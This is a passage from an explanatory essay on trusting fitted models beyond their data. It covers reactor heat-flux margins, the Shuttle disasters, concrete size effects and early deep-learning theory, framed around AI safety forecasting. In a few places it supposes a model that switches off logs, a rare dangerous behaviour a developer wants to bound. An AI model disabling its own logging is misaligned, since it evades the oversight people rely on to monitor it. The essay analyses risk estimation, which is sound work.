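Certification therefore depends mostly on measuring the model's error. Companies usually fit the model to 70 or 80 per cent of the data and test it on the rest. When they measure the error, they also have to apply the model as they will for a reactor. For a bundle of 25 rods, a computer program might divide the surrounding water into 1,728 small volumes and predict a critical heat flux for each. In the laboratory, engineers know which sensor's reading jumped first, but they won't know this when they analyse a reactor. They therefore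 compare the measurement with the prediction for the volume that the model places closest to the transition, even if the jump happened elsewhere. If they later change the program that calculates the water flow, they normally have to measure the errors again.

### Where engineers may use the model

A company has to define the model's application domain, usually by giving a minimum and a maximum for each input. With two inputs, these limits form a rectangle, and with six they form a six-dimensional box. A computer can easily check whether a condition falls inside the box, but the box nearly always includes conditions that nobody has tested. If all the low-pressure tests used a low flow and all the high-pressure tests used a high flow, the box would still include low pressure with high flow.

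Kaizer and colleagues therefore distinguish the box from the expected domain, which is the set of conditions likely to occur in the reactor. One engineer called its shape a "hyper-jelly bean". Such an irregular shape is hard to define in a program, so reviewers look at how the test data cover different parts of the box.

| Part of the box | Usual treatment |
|---|---|
| Tests all around and within it | Engineers may use the model |
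| A small gap surrounded by tests | Engineers may generally use the model |
| An edge with few tests | Use near the data is reasonable, but use further out needs another justification |
| Far from any test, but the model is known to be cautious there | Engineers may use the model |
| Far from any test, with unknown behaviour | Engineers should not use the model |

Reviewers usually look for gaps by plotting the tests for every pair of inputs, which takes 15 plots for six inputs. If the reactor might operate in a sparse region, the company can show that the model errs on the safe side there, add a penalty to the predictions in that region, or show that the fuel cannot reach those conditions. Outside the box, the program should report an error, and some programs stop immediately.

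Engineers also need new tests when the geometry changes. *Prediction of Critical Heat Flux in Rod Bundles* (2026), for example, takes neural networks trained on experiments in simple tubes and checks them against experiments on 5-by-5 bundles, where the assumptions behind the tube data may not hold.

A model can be unreliable even where there are data. The dangerous case is a non-conservative subregion, a part of the domain where the transition happens at a lower heat flux than the model predicts, by more than the margin allows. Reviewers traditionally looked for such regions by plotting the errors against one input at a time. Kaizer (2015) tested the standard checks by putting a non-conservative subregion into a model. The checks missed it, but a new method that considers several inputs together found it.

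Suppose a company runs 100 tests, half of them at low pressure. In five of the low-pressure tests the flow is also high, and the measured heat flux averages only 80 per cent of the prediction. In the other 95, it averages 100 per cent. The low-pressure tests as a group then average 98 per cent, which is hard to distinguish from 100 when individual tests typically vary by 10 percentage points. A plot of the results against pressure therefore hides the problem, and so does a plot against flow.

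NRC reviewers have since used the new method to find several non-conservative subregions, which led to further analysis or testing. It can handle only three inputs at a time, though, and a clean result means only that reviewers found no obvious problem. Making more comparisons also raises the chance of a false alarm. If reviewers make 14 independent comparisons, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, they have a better than even chance of getting at least one.

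### Calculating the margin

To turn the errors into an operating limit, engineers divide the measured critical heat flux by the predicted one for each test. A ratio below 1 means the transition came at a lower heat flux than predicted. For pressurised-water reactors, the NRC's standard is a 95 per cent probability, at 95 per cent confidence, that the hottest rod avoids the transition during normal operation and foreseeable disturbances. Most other countries apply a similar standard, according to *On a Best-Estimate Approach to the Calculation of Dryout Probability* (Adamsson and Le Corre, 2011).

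If the ratios follow a bell curve, the limit is

limit = 1 / (m − k · s)

Here m is the average ratio, s is the standard deviation, and k is a tolerance factor that depends on the number of tests. With unlimited tests, k would be 1.645, because 5 per cent of a bell curve lies more than 1.645 standard deviations below the average. With fewer tests, k is larger to allow for the chance that the sample makes the model look better than it is.

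Suppose the ratio of measured to predicted critical heat flux has an average of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1 over 100 tests. The tolerance factor is about 1.93, so engineers can be 95 per cent confident that at least 95 per cent of all such ratios are above 1 − 1.93 × 0.1, or 0.807. The predicted critical heat flux must therefore be at least 1/0.807, or 1.24, times the operating heat flux everywhere in the core. Where the model predicts a critical heat flux of 1.5 megawatts per square metre, the cladding may give off at most 1.21.

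| Number of tests | Tolerance factor | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.91 | 1.41 |
| 20 | 2.40 | 1.32 |
| 100 | 1.93 | 1.24 |
| Unlimited | 1.645 | 1.20 |

A company gains little from running more than 100 tests, because most of the margin covers the scatter in the predictions. A better model helps more. If it reduced the standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.05, 100 tests would give a limit of 1.11.

Engineers can also set the bound without assuming a bell curve, by running 59 tests and taking the lowest ratio. The chance that all 59 ratios come from the upper 95 per cent of the distribution is 0.95^59, or just under 5 per cent.

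This standard allows up to a 1 in 20 chance of a transition on a rod running exactly at the limit, which is much less strict than the logging developer's maximum of 1 in 5,000. Meeting that maximum with the same 100 tests would raise the required ratio from 1.24 to about 1.68. It would also depend on the bell curve being accurate for events far rarer than any that 100 tests are likely to contain.

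One reason 1 in 20 can be acceptable is that a transition does not always damage the fuel. In 2008, a grid disturbance quickly slowed the main pumps at the Swedish reactor Forsmark 2, and calculations indicated that a few fuel assemblies had briefly dried out. *End of Life Inspection of Fuel That Had Experienced Transient Dryout* (Aspman and Schrire, 2018) reports that the operators removed all the assemblies that might have been affected and put the others back after a detailed inspection of the worst case.

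Some engineers would therefore like to replace the heat-flux limit with one based on how hot the cladding gets and for how long, especially for newer, tougher materials. But in *Investigating Post-CHF Heat Transfer Behavior During Dryout and Rewet Cycles*, Moon, Allar and Pacheco Duarte point to large uncertainties in predicting heat transfer after the transition. The current limit avoids most of that problem by keeping reactors in the regime engineers understand better.

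### What the margin does not cover

The 1.24 covers the scatter between predictions and measurements, and the risk of an unlucky sample. It assumes that the tests represent the conditions in the reactor. But engineers usually take the measurements under steady conditions, then use the model for disturbances in which power and flow change quickly. Kaizer and colleagues report that engineers have traditionally regarded this as cautious and often run a few tests with changing conditions to confirm it. Adamsson and Le Corre expect larger errors when conditions change quickly. Both could be right, since a model's predictions can err on the safe side on average and still scatter more.

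The margin also offers limited protection if engineers give the model the wrong inputs. In early 1988, one corner rod dried out in each of four fuel assemblies at Oskarshamn 2, a boiling-water reactor in Sweden. Each assembly sits inside a metal box called a channel, and the operators had reused some old channels in neighbouring positions. Radiation had bent these channels, which widened the water-filled gaps between assemblies. Water slows neutrons, which makes fission more likely, so the power in the corner rods rose from 1.04 to 1.38 times the average without the operators knowing.

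In *Analysis of the Dryout Incident in the Oskarshamn 2 Boiling Water Reactor*, Becker, Engström and colleagues (1989) recalculated the conditions of the incident and used them as inputs to eight published formulas. Three formulas predicted the power at which dryout occurred to within about 1 per cent, but two others were off by 17 and 31 per cent. The close matches are slightly weaker evidence than they appear, because the researchers had to estimate how far the channels had bent. The formula used at the reactor gave a prediction that was 7 per cent too high.

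The bending was a bigger problem than that 7 per cent. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 89-69* (1989) reports that it caused an error of about 15 per cent in the calculated safety ratio, and that the operators unknowingly ran the reactor beyond its safety limit. The NRC's *Bulletin 90-02* (1990) warned that reused channels could reduce the ratio by up to 0.20, compared with at most 0.04 for channels used only once, and told American operators to take the bending into account. A perfect theory of boiling would not have prevented the accident, because it would have used the same wrong figure for the power.

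### Safety factors and growing cracks

Structural engineers often use a simpler kind of margin. A large passenger aircraft must withstand 1.5 times the greatest load its designers expect in service. Under American building rules, engineers commonly multiply the weight of a structure by 1.2 and the weight of people and furniture by 1.6, because people and furniture are harder to predict. If a floor weighs 3 kilonewtons per square metre and people and furniture add up to 2 more, engineers design it for 6.8 instead of 5.

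Such factors allow for variation in loads, materials and workmanship, but they may not protect against fatigue, in which repeated loading makes a crack grow. A part that survives 1.5 times its maximum load once can still break after a million smaller loads. Engineers predict fatigue with another fitted law.

In the early 1960s, Paul Paris and his colleagues proposed what engineers now call the Paris law:

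da/dN = C · (ΔK)^m

The left-hand side is the growth in crack length, a, per load cycle. ΔK measures how much the stress around the crack's tip changes during each cycle. Engineers use the theory of elasticity to calculate it from the load and the crack's length and shape. C and m are constants fitted to tests on the material. For many steels, m is about 3, so doubling ΔK makes the crack grow about eight times faster. Under a constant load, ΔK grows with the square root of the crack's length, so a crack four times as long also grows about eight times faster.

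The law works well only in a middle range of ΔK. Long cracks hardly grow below a threshold ΔK, and they grow faster than the law predicts when the part is close to breaking. Very short cracks, no longer than a few of the metal's grains, can grow faster than predicted and may grow even below the threshold for long cracks. Designers therefore often assume that a new part already contains a crack long enough for the law to apply.

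Engineers also limit how long they rely on the prediction. Suppose inspectors can reliably find a crack in an aircraft part once it is 4 millimetres long, the part might break when the crack reaches 25 millimetres, and the law predicts that this growth takes 350,000 load cycles. If inspectors check the part every 100,000 cycles, they have at least three chances to find the crack. If it grows twice as fast as predicted, they still have at least one, but if it grows five times as fast, it could reach 25 millimetres between two inspections. The law therefore does not have to be accurate over the aircraft's whole life, but engineers still need a reason to rule out very large errors between inspections.

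### Did theory make steam boilers safe?

Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, draws the opposite lesson from engineering history. He argues that AI developers need a deeper theory of learning, and uses steam engines as a precedent. After a steamboat boiler explosion killed ten people in Norwich in 1817, a parliamentary committee investigated. Its practical advice was to use wrought iron instead of cast iron, fit safety valves and test boilers under pressure.

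Hoogland compares this advice to building more interpretable AI systems, adding guardrails and testing for dangerous capabilities. According to Hoogland, these measures help, but engineers eventually also needed thermodynamics and theories of sudden change to understand when machines would fail.

The history of boilers gives this argument only partial support. Grace's Guide's *Boiler Explosions* lists the main causes as too much pressure, too little water, and poor design or construction. Thermodynamics explains how much work an engine can get from heat, but not when a corroded iron plate will tear. A simple balance of forces is more useful for that. It shows that the stress in the wall of a cylindrical boiler is roughly the pressure times the radius divided by the wall's thickness, so if corrosion removes half the thickness, the stress doubles. But someone still has to find out how strong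 the iron is and how much has corroded.

A pressure test avoids part of this problem. Engineers fill the boiler with cold water and raise the pressure well above the working level. If the boiler holds, they have direct evidence that it was strong enough on that day, whatever the condition of the iron. The evidence weakens as the boiler corrodes, so they have to repeat the test.

Regular boiler inspection came slowly in Britain. Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* quotes a complaint that factory boilers, often run by inexperienced people, were not inspected at all. According to the Science and Industry Museum, the engineer William Fairbairn proposed a private inspection service, and in 1854 the Manchester Steam Users' Association began sending engineers to inspect its members' boilers.

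The best statistical evidence on why boilers became safer comes from steamboats on America's western rivers. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* analyzes data on their explosions, deaths and traffic. An 1838 federal law had no dramatic effect, while an 1852 law sharply reduced explosions at first. But boilers had been getting steadily safer per person-mile from the beginning. The paper concludes that the government may have done more for safety by doing and spreading basic research on boilers than by regulating them.

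That finding supports Hoogland's view that research matters, but not the claim that safety had to wait for a fundamental theory. The best-known American research of the period, done by the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia in the 1830s, was mostly experiments on boilers and the strength of iron. Physicists didn't work out the main laws of thermodynamics until around 1850, and a general theory of how cracks make metal break came in the twentieth century.

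Hoogland's argument is stronger as a warning about the harm that can come from learning without a theory. Safety in Engineering's *Learning from Ignorance* (2022) describes many decades in which designers and operators improved boilers largely by learning from accidents, their own and other people's. Thousands of people died on American steamboats in the first half of the nineteenth century. Engineers could keep learning this way because each explosion did limited damage and they could build the next boiler differently. If even one failure would be unacceptable, engineers need either a way to produce that failure safely, as they do with electrically heated rods, or a theory good enough to replace the experiment.

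## What went wrong when engineers trusted a fit outside its range?

Reactor engineers test fuel designs to the point of failure and then keep reactors within the tested conditions. Other engineers have relied on fitted laws in untested conditions. This contributed to the loss of the Space Shuttles Challenger and Columbia, each with seven astronauts on board. It also led designers to overestimate the strength of thick concrete slabs for decades. Engineers needed a better theory to correct the concrete formula. Before both Shuttle accidents, engineers already had data or calculations that should have worried them, and the failure was largely one of judgement.

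### Challenger

Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, when hot gas leaked through a joint in one of its solid-fuel boosters. Each joint relied on rubber O-rings to keep the gas in. On several earlier flights the gas had eroded part of a ring or blown past it, and NASA had kept flying.

The physicist Richard Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report on the accident, describes how engineers modelled the erosion. They assumed that a jet of hot gas struck the ring, and used ordinary physics to calculate the heat at the point where the gas came to a stop. To convert heat into depth, they turned to data on a similar material. The points fell roughly along a straight line on a logarithmic plot, which suggested

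erosion depth = k · (heat)^0.58

where k is a constant and 0.58 is the slope that fitted best. After the engineers adjusted some other numbers, the model agreed with the erosion seen in flight, which went as deep as a third of the ring's radius.

Feynman wrote of the formula that "there is nothing much so wrong with this as believing the answer". Some of the data points showed erosion twice as deep as the curve predicted, and others half as deep. The strength of the jet was also unpredictable, because it depended on holes that formed in the putty protecting the joint. Suppose a typical ring erodes by a third of its radius. According to the formula, the heat would have to rise 6.6-fold to erode the full radius. But a ring that erodes twice as deeply as the curve predicts would need only twice the heat.

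NASA officials claimed "a safety factor of three" because, in an experiment, an O-ring failed only when engineers cut it a full radius deep, three times the deepest erosion on an earlier flight. Feynman thought this misused the term. A safety factor only makes sense for a structure that works as designed under its expected load. For example, engineers might design a bridge to carry three times its expected load without damage. If the expected load cracks a beam a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. The O-rings were not supposed to erode, so any erosion meant the joint was not working as intended. Nobody understood why some rings eroded more than others, so nobody could rule out three times as much erosion on the next flight.

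The reactor margin in the previous section was also a ratio, but engineers calculated it from the scatter in tests that reached the point of failure. The officials' ratio did not account for scatter or for the possibility of gas blowing past a ring that had hardly eroded.

Feynman found a similar loss of margin in the Shuttle's main engines, although they worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight. The original rule certified an engine for half the time that two sample engines had run without failure. Inspectors later found cracks in some turbine blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. The new rule allowed blades to run for that full time, rather than half of it, or about 690 seconds. Even as an estimate of when cracks began, 1,375 seconds was too generous, because the previous inspection had been at 1,100 seconds and the cracks could have formed at any point in between.

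### The flights without damage

The erosion formula had no term for the temperature of the rubber, which seals less well when it is cold. Challenger launched at about 31°F (−1 °C), and the coldest earlier launch had been at 53°F (12 °C). The evening before the launch, engineers and managers discussed the cold in a three-hour teleconference. They looked at the seven flights with damaged rings, which had launched at 53 to 75°F and showed no obvious trend with temperature. A teaching extract from the University of Waterloo uses the episode to show the danger of judging a trend from only part of the data.

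The other 16 flights, which had no damage, had all launched at 66°F or warmer.

| Launch temperature | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|
| Below 66°F | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 19 | 3 |

If temperature had made no difference, there would have been about a 1 in 250 chance that the four coldest flights were all among the seven with damage.

Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, fitted a curve to data from all 23 flights. They estimated at least a 13 per cent chance that an O-ring joint would fail catastrophically at 31°F, and found that waiting for 60°F would have cut the risk to about 2 per cent. They used only data from before the accident and needed no theory of how cold rubber behaves.

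Their forecast was itself an extrapolation, to a temperature 22°F below the coldest earlier launch, so the 13 per cent is a rough figure. But officials needed some reason to think the rings would seal at 31°F, and no earlier flight provided one, so the decision to launch did not depend on whether the risk was 5 or 30 per cent.

### Columbia

About 82 seconds after Columbia's launch on 16 January 2003, a large piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. While the Shuttle was in orbit, engineers used a program called Crater to estimate the damage to the tiles that protect its underside from the heat of re-entry. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gives the formula as

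p = 0.0195 · (L/d)^0.45 · d · ρ^0.27 · (V − V*)^(2/3) / (S^(1/4) · T^(1/6))

Here p is the depth to which the debris penetrates the tile. L, d and ρ are the debris's length, diameter and density, V is the part of its speed directed straight into the tile, and V* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating. S and T are the tile's strength and density. Engineers developed the original equation in 1966 for tiny meteoroids hitting Apollo spacecraft, then adapted it to tiles between 1979 and 1985.

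Engineers checked the Crater formula against tests with pieces of debris no larger than 3 cubic inches. The investigation board's best estimate for the foam that hit Columbia was 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times that size, and one estimate made during the mission was 640 times that size. But most of the foam's properties were within the formula's stated limits.

| Input | Stated limits | Columbia's foam |
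|---|---|---|
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Density (pounds per cubic foot) | 1 to 3 | 2.4 |
| Speed (feet per second) | Up to 810 | About 700 |
| Diameter (inches) | 0.4 to 2.0 | 6 |

Only the diameter was outside its limits, by a factor of three. The limits were also much wider than the tests, just as the box around a reactor model's data includes untested corners. They would have allowed a cylinder 2 inches across and 40 inches long, with about 42 times the volume of the largest test piece.

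Crater predicted that the foam would penetrate deeper than the thickness of the tile, which could let hot gas reach the aluminium underneath. The analysts discounted the prediction because Crater had overestimated the damage in tests with small debris, and because the formula ignored a stronger layer at the base of each tile. The second reason was sensible, but the first was another extrapolation, since nobody knew whether Crater would still overestimate the damage from a piece 400 times larger.

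The analysts relied on an even weaker extrapolation for the front edge of the wing, which is made of reinforced carbon-carbon, a different material from the tiles. A similar formula, based on tests with ice, implied that debris would break through this material if it struck at more than 15 degrees. On one of its possible paths, the foam would have hit the front edge at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, the analysts concluded that it would not break through at that angle.

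However, the foam and the ice differed in mass as well as density. The ice cylinders in the tests were 3.75 inches long and 0.875 inches across, so each weighed roughly 34 grams. Columbia's foam weighed about 760 grams, over 20 times as much. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the foam had breached the front edge of the wing, and that hot gas entered during re-entry and melted the structure inside.

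Crater therefore predicted serious damage to one part of the wing, but the fatal damage occurred in another. Even a perfect formula for tiles would not have predicted the breach. More detailed simulations could handle larger debris, but Boeing and NASA had not approved them for this use because comparing their results with tests takes time. Looking at the wing during the mission would have been the most useful step. Engineers asked for images of it in orbit, but managers declined to get them.

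The managers' confidence came partly from the Shuttle's record. At a review before an earlier flight, officials had argued that foam had not caused dangerous damage in 112 flights. Under the same crude assumptions as for the logging trend, the chance of dangerous damage on the next flight would be about 1 in 114. But the board found only six earlier flights on which a large piece of foam had come off this part of the tank, and two of those were identified only after the accident. After six harmless cases, the same assumptions give a 1 in 8 chance that the next one will be dangerous.

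### Deep concrete beams

A loaded concrete beam can fail in shear, when a diagonal crack opens and the concrete on either side slides apart. Builders can add vertical steel bars to resist this, but they often leave them out of thick slabs to save work. For decades, the American Concrete Institute (ACI), whose code guides building design in the United States, commonly used a formula for the shear strength of concrete without such bars:

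V = 2 · √f · b · d

V is the shear force in pounds, f is the concrete's compressive strength in pounds per square inch, b is the beam's width in inches, and d is its depth in inches from the compressed face to the main steel bars. Under this formula, a beam twice as deep can carry twice the shear force.

Collins, Quach and Bentz (2020), in *Shear Behaviour of Thick Slabs*, report that the tests behind the 2014 code's shear rules used specimens with an average depth of 340 millimetres. They built a strip of slab 4 metres thick and a companion specimen 300 millimetres thick from the same supply of concrete. The thin specimen's strength was 93 per cent of the code's prediction, but the thick one failed under a load of 685 kilonewtons, about a quarter of the code's prediction for it.

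| Source of the prediction | Load at failure (kilonewtons) |
|---|---|
| ACI's 2014 code | 2,615 |
| Canadian code, based on a theory of how cracks transmit force | 675 |
| ACI's 2019 code | 394 |
| Measured | 685 |

Before the test, the researchers asked academics and practising engineers to predict the result. Half of the 66 predictions were between 1.5 and 5.5 times too high, so experience with ordinary beams did not help much either.

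Engineers disagree about why deep beams are weaker for their size. One explanation is that they release more energy when they crack, and Zdeněk Bažant, an engineer at Northwestern University, derived a correction from this idea. Bazant and Kim (1984), in *Size Effect in Shear Failure of Longitudinally Reinforced Beams*, applied it to beams. Yu, Le and colleagues (2015), in *Comparison of Main Models for Size Effect on Shear Strength*, give a short version of the derivation. When a crack grows, the concrete around it relaxes and releases stored energy. The crack can keep growing if this pays for the new crack surface, which leads to

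v² · (f1 · D + f2 · w) = 2 · E · G

Here v is the shear force per unit of cross-section at failure, D is the beam's depth and E is the concrete's stiffness. G is the energy needed to create each unit of crack area. The constants f1 and f2 depend on the beam's shape, and w is the width of the damaged band around the crack, which depends on the size of the stones in the concrete. Solving for v gives

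v = v0 / √(1 + D/D0)

where D0 equals w · f2/f1, and v0 is the strength of a very small beam.

According to this theory, the damaged band supplies most of the energy in a small beam. Its width does not depend on the size of the beam, so v hardly changes with depth. In a large beam, most of the energy comes from the surrounding concrete, and v falls with the square root of the depth. Beams shift between these regimes around D0, which plays a similar role to the Reynolds number for fluid in a pipe. Even a large number of tests on small beams would mostly show the regime where depth hardly matters.

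The derivation gives the shape of the curve, but engineers still have to fit v0 and D0 to test data. The derivation also assumes that large and small beams have similarly shaped cracks when they fail, an assumption researchers have checked in experiments.

ACI adopted this correction in its 2019 code, known as ACI 318-19. Northwestern University's *After a 35-Year Push, Bažant’s Size Effect Law Adopted* gives the factor as

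size factor = √(2 / (1 + d/10))

with d in inches and a maximum value of 1. At a depth of 40 inches, it is √(2/5), or 0.63.

| Depth (inches) | Size factor | Strength relative to a 10-inch beam, without the factor | Strength relative to a 10-inch beam, with the factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 0.82 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 40 | 0.63 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 80 | 0.47 | 8 | 3.8 |
| 160 | 0.34 | 16 | 5.5 |

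With D0 set to 10 inches, Bažant's formula predicts that strength per unit area should be 2.8 times lower in Collins and colleagues' thick specimen than in their thin one, which is about the drop they measured. The 2019 code's prediction of 394 kilonewtons is lower than this drop alone would suggest because the code also predicts less strength for beams with little lengthwise steel. *Development of One-Way Shear Design Provisions of ACI 318-19 for Reinforced Concrete* gives the full equation, in which strength grows with the cube root of the proportion of steel.

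### Could a better fit have corrected the concrete formula?

Yu and colleagues explain why fitting the effect of size without a theory goes wrong, even with the hundreds of shear tests engineers had by 2015. In a database of 784 tests, 87 per cent of the beams were less than 20 inches deep and none was deeper than 10 feet, although builders had made girders over 46 feet deep. The larger test beams also tended to have much less lengthwise steel, so the tests differed in more than size.

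In a simple power law fitted to these data, strength per unit area falls with the cube root of depth. When Yu and colleagues removed tests until beams of different sizes were comparable in other respects, the strength of large beams fell with roughly the square root of depth, as the theory predicts. A tenfold increase in depth leaves 46 per cent of the strength per unit area under the cube-root law, but 32 per cent under the square-root law. The 2020 scaling law for language models had a similar problem, because it fitted a straight line to a curved relation.

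Yu and colleagues also tested whether the usual error statistics could detect an absurd formula. They added a wave to their size factor, so that the predicted strength per unit area rose and fell by up to 14 per cent as beams got deeper. The typical error across the database increased only from 25.0 to 26.2 per cent. Large differences between concretes and laboratories hid the mistake. The researchers recommend judging formulas first on sets of beams that differ in size but share the same laboratory and concrete.

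Researchers still disagree about why deep beams fail, despite the theory's success. Collins and colleagues think that cracks in thick slabs open so wide that their rough surfaces no longer grip each other. Yu and colleagues argue from computer simulations that this grip carries little of the force in large beams. Yet the Canadian code, which relies on Collins's explanation, predicted the failure of the 4-metre slab to within 2 per cent. Dönmez and Bažant (2019) found that another rival theory, also based on cracks, predicts nearly the same size effect as Bažant's, differing by up to 15 per cent.

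Designers can therefore get a useful correction without agreeing on the mechanism, at least at tested depths. The disagreement matters more at depths beyond those tested. Yu and colleagues point out that one formula in an international model code implies that doubling the depth of a very deep beam adds no strength. Under Bažant's law, it adds about 41 per cent.

The correction also has limits. Laughery, Ichinose and colleagues (2025), in *Large Scale Experimental Tests of Size Effect in Pile Caps*, tested pile caps, the concrete blocks that spread a building's weight over its piles. Strength per unit area fell by about 20 per cent when they increased the depth from 0.25 to 1 metre, whereas the 2019 factor predicts a 36 per cent drop. In the 2025 code, ACI added a minimum value for the concrete's shear strength. StructurePoint (2026), a company that makes design software, explains that the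 earlier rule could push the predicted strength of large, lightly reinforced members towards zero. Taylor and Zeisler, in *Code Update*, add that ACI restored its older shear equations for some walls and foundations.

These changes make the code less cautious, but other evidence suggests that some designs need more caution. Northwestern University expected the 2019 rules to cut the failure rate of very large concrete structures from about 1 in 1,000 to close to 1 in a million. Aguilar, Popok and colleagues found a major improvement in *Reliability Evaluation of ACI 318 Strength Reduction Factor for One-Way Shear* (2024), but large members without vertical bars still fell short of the desired reliability. They called for more tests on large beams and slabs.

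Builders can also avoid much of the problem by adding vertical bars. Collins and colleagues found that a modest number of bars greatly reduces the effect of size, because they limit how far the cracks can open. The 2019 code therefore still allows the old formula for beams with enough bars. Changing the design so that the formula applies can be safer than trying to predict how a very deep beam behaves without them.

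### Different failures, different remedies

In all three cases, the formula's agreement with past data was little evidence of its accuracy in the new conditions. But theory would have been more useful in some cases than in others. NASA could have seen the danger to Challenger by adding 16 flights to a graph. Images might have shown the damage to Columbia's wing, and a preflight test with a large piece of foam could have shown that such damage was possible.

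Engineers can't always run the equivalent test on concrete. The 4-metre specimen weighed 48 tonnes, and it was still thinner than the 5.4-metre foundation of the Wilshire Grand Center, a tower in Los Angeles. The foundation's designers accounted for the effect of size. For structures larger than any specimen, engineers need a reason to choose one curve over another, and the energy argument provides one.

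The logging developer is in a similar position, because the planned model is much larger than any model tested. The Shuttle cases are a warning against dismissing a bad forecast. Suppose the developer's curve predicted a rate of 1 in 3,000, above the limit of 1 in 5,000. The developer could reasonably object that nobody had tested the curve at that scale. But the true rate could then be higher than predicted as well as lower, so the objection would be a reason to investigate before going ahead.

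## What can first-principles theory of deep learning predict today?

The energy argument for concrete gave engineers a reason to prefer one curve over another at depths nobody had tested. Deep learning theory has a few results of that kind. Researchers have derived some completely, though usually for simplified networks. Others rest partly on assumptions checked only in experiments, and many of the regularities developers rely on have no derivation.

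Simon and colleagues argue that a theory of training is on its way. They start from the fact that deep learning researchers, unlike those in most sciences, can write down the architecture, data, objective and learning rule exactly and record every parameter at every step. Prediction is still hard because billions of parameters affect one another and nobody has a simple description of the data. Theorists work around this by solving simplified networks exactly, studying what happens as a network becomes infinitely large, or finding a regularity in experiments and explaining it afterwards.

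### A sudden improvement that theorists can calculate

An ordinary network multiplies its input by a table of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function, and repeats this in each layer. A deep linear network omits the nonlinear function. It can only represent straight-line relations, but its training is still complicated because the weights of different layers are multiplied together.

In 2014, Andrew Saxe and colleagues solved the training of such networks exactly, for carefully chosen starting weights and simplified inputs. The relation between inputs and outputs splits into separate patterns, which the network learns independently. In a two-layer network, a pattern of true strength s follows

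du/dt = 2u(s − u)

where u is the strength the network has learned so far and t is training time. Growth is slow at first because u is close to zero, then speeds up, and stops when u reaches s.

If u starts at 0.001, the network has half-learned a pattern of strength 10 at time 0.46, one of strength 1 at time 3.5, and one of strength 0.1 at time 23. The total error therefore has long flat stretches interrupted by fairly sudden drops. The error curve alone doesn't show whether a flat stretch means that learning has finished, but someone who knew the strengths of the patterns could calculate when the next drop would come.

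No one can do this for a large language model. Simon and colleagues report that nonlinear networks also tend to learn simpler functions before more complex ones, but knowing this general tendency is much less useful than knowing when a model will learn a particular skill. To predict that for a dangerous skill, a developer would need a list of the patterns behind it and an equation for how a transformer learns each of them.

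### The stability limit

Another exact result predicts when training itself becomes unstable. Take a model with one parameter, and let x be its distance from the best value. If the loss is quadratic with curvature h, it equals ½hx², and its slope is hx. Gradient descent, the basic learning rule, moves the parameter against the slope by an amount proportional to the learning rate η:

new x = x − ηhx = (1 − ηh)x

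Each step therefore multiplies the error by 1 − ηh. The error shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, so a positive curvature h must be below 2/η. With a learning rate η of 0.01, the limit is 200.

| Curvature h | Factor per step | What happens to the error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | Shrinks steadily |
| 150 | −0.5 | Overshoots each time, but shrinks |
| 200 | −1 | Swings back and forth forever |
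| 210 | −1.1 | Swings and grows 117-fold in 50 steps |

A real network has a different curvature in every direction, and researchers call the largest the sharpness. Simon and colleagues describe 2021 experiments in which Jeremy Cohen and colleagues trained three architectures on a standard set of small images, using all the data at every step. At each learning rate η, the sharpness rose to about 2/η and then hovered at or just above that value. Researchers call this the edge of stability.

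On a purely quadratic loss, training would blow up as soon as the sharpness passed the limit. In a real network, the curvature changes as the parameters move, and this turns out to stabilise training. A model with two parameters shows how. Suppose the loss is ½h(y)x², so that the curvature in the x direction depends on a second parameter, y. Gradient descent then changes y by

−½ηh′(y)x²

where h′(y) is the rate at which the curvature changes with y. This step always moves y towards lower curvature, and its size depends on the square of the swing in x. While x is nearly still, the effect is negligible. Once the curvature exceeds 2/η, the swings grow and push y towards a flatter region, until the curvature falls below the limit and the swings die down. It works much like a thermostat.

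Alex Damian and colleagues derived a more general version of this account in 2022. In 2025, Cohen and colleagues described the whole path of training as a smooth downhill flow plus oscillations, and their predictions closely matched the paths of real networks.

Theorists can derive where the limit lies and why the sharpness stays near it. They can't yet explain why the sharpness of a realistic network keeps rising until it reaches the limit, though they have proved that it does in deep linear networks. The results are also most complete for training that uses all the data at every step, whereas developers train language models on small batches with more complicated learning rules.

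Even so, the limit shows what a derivation adds. If a researcher halves the learning rate, the formula predicts, without a new fit, that the sharpness will settle at twice its previous value. This is the kind of prediction about an intervention that Woodward had in mind. The limit is mainly useful for keeping a training run stable, and a stable run can still produce a model that switches off logs.

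### Carrying settings from a narrow network to a wide one

Developers have more use for a theory of how the learning rate should change with a network's width (the number of neurons in each layer). A neuron adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a weight. The weights start out random, so the weighted inputs partly cancel, and the total stays at a reasonable size if each weight has a magnitude of about 1/√n.

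A training step, by contrast, tends to shift all the weights in directions that change the total the same way. The learning rules commonly used for language models change each weight by roughly the learning rate, η. If each input is about 1 in size, the total for a neuron with n inputs then changes by about nη. With η = 0.001, that is about 0.26 for a neuron with 256 inputs, but 8.2 for one with 8,192. To keep the change the same in the larger neuron, the developer has to divide the learning rate by 32.

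Greg Yang and colleagues worked out such rules for all the layers of a network. They write the learning rate as

η = η0 · (width)^c

so that the developer tunes η0 once and the theory supplies the exponent c. In the example, c is −1. They did the same for the size of the starting weights.

They found that, as width goes to infinity, every choice of exponents for which training neither stalls nor explodes leads to one of two behaviours. In one, each weight moves so little that the network's internal features, the quantities it computes from its input, stay as they were at the random start. In the other, the features adapt to the data. Since most tasks require learned features, Yang and colleagues recommend the exponents that allow this, which they call the maximal update parametrisation, or μP.

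In an experiment with transformers of different widths, the best learning rate fell as width increased under the usual settings but stayed nearly constant under μP. Researchers could therefore tune a narrow network and use the same η0 for a wide one.

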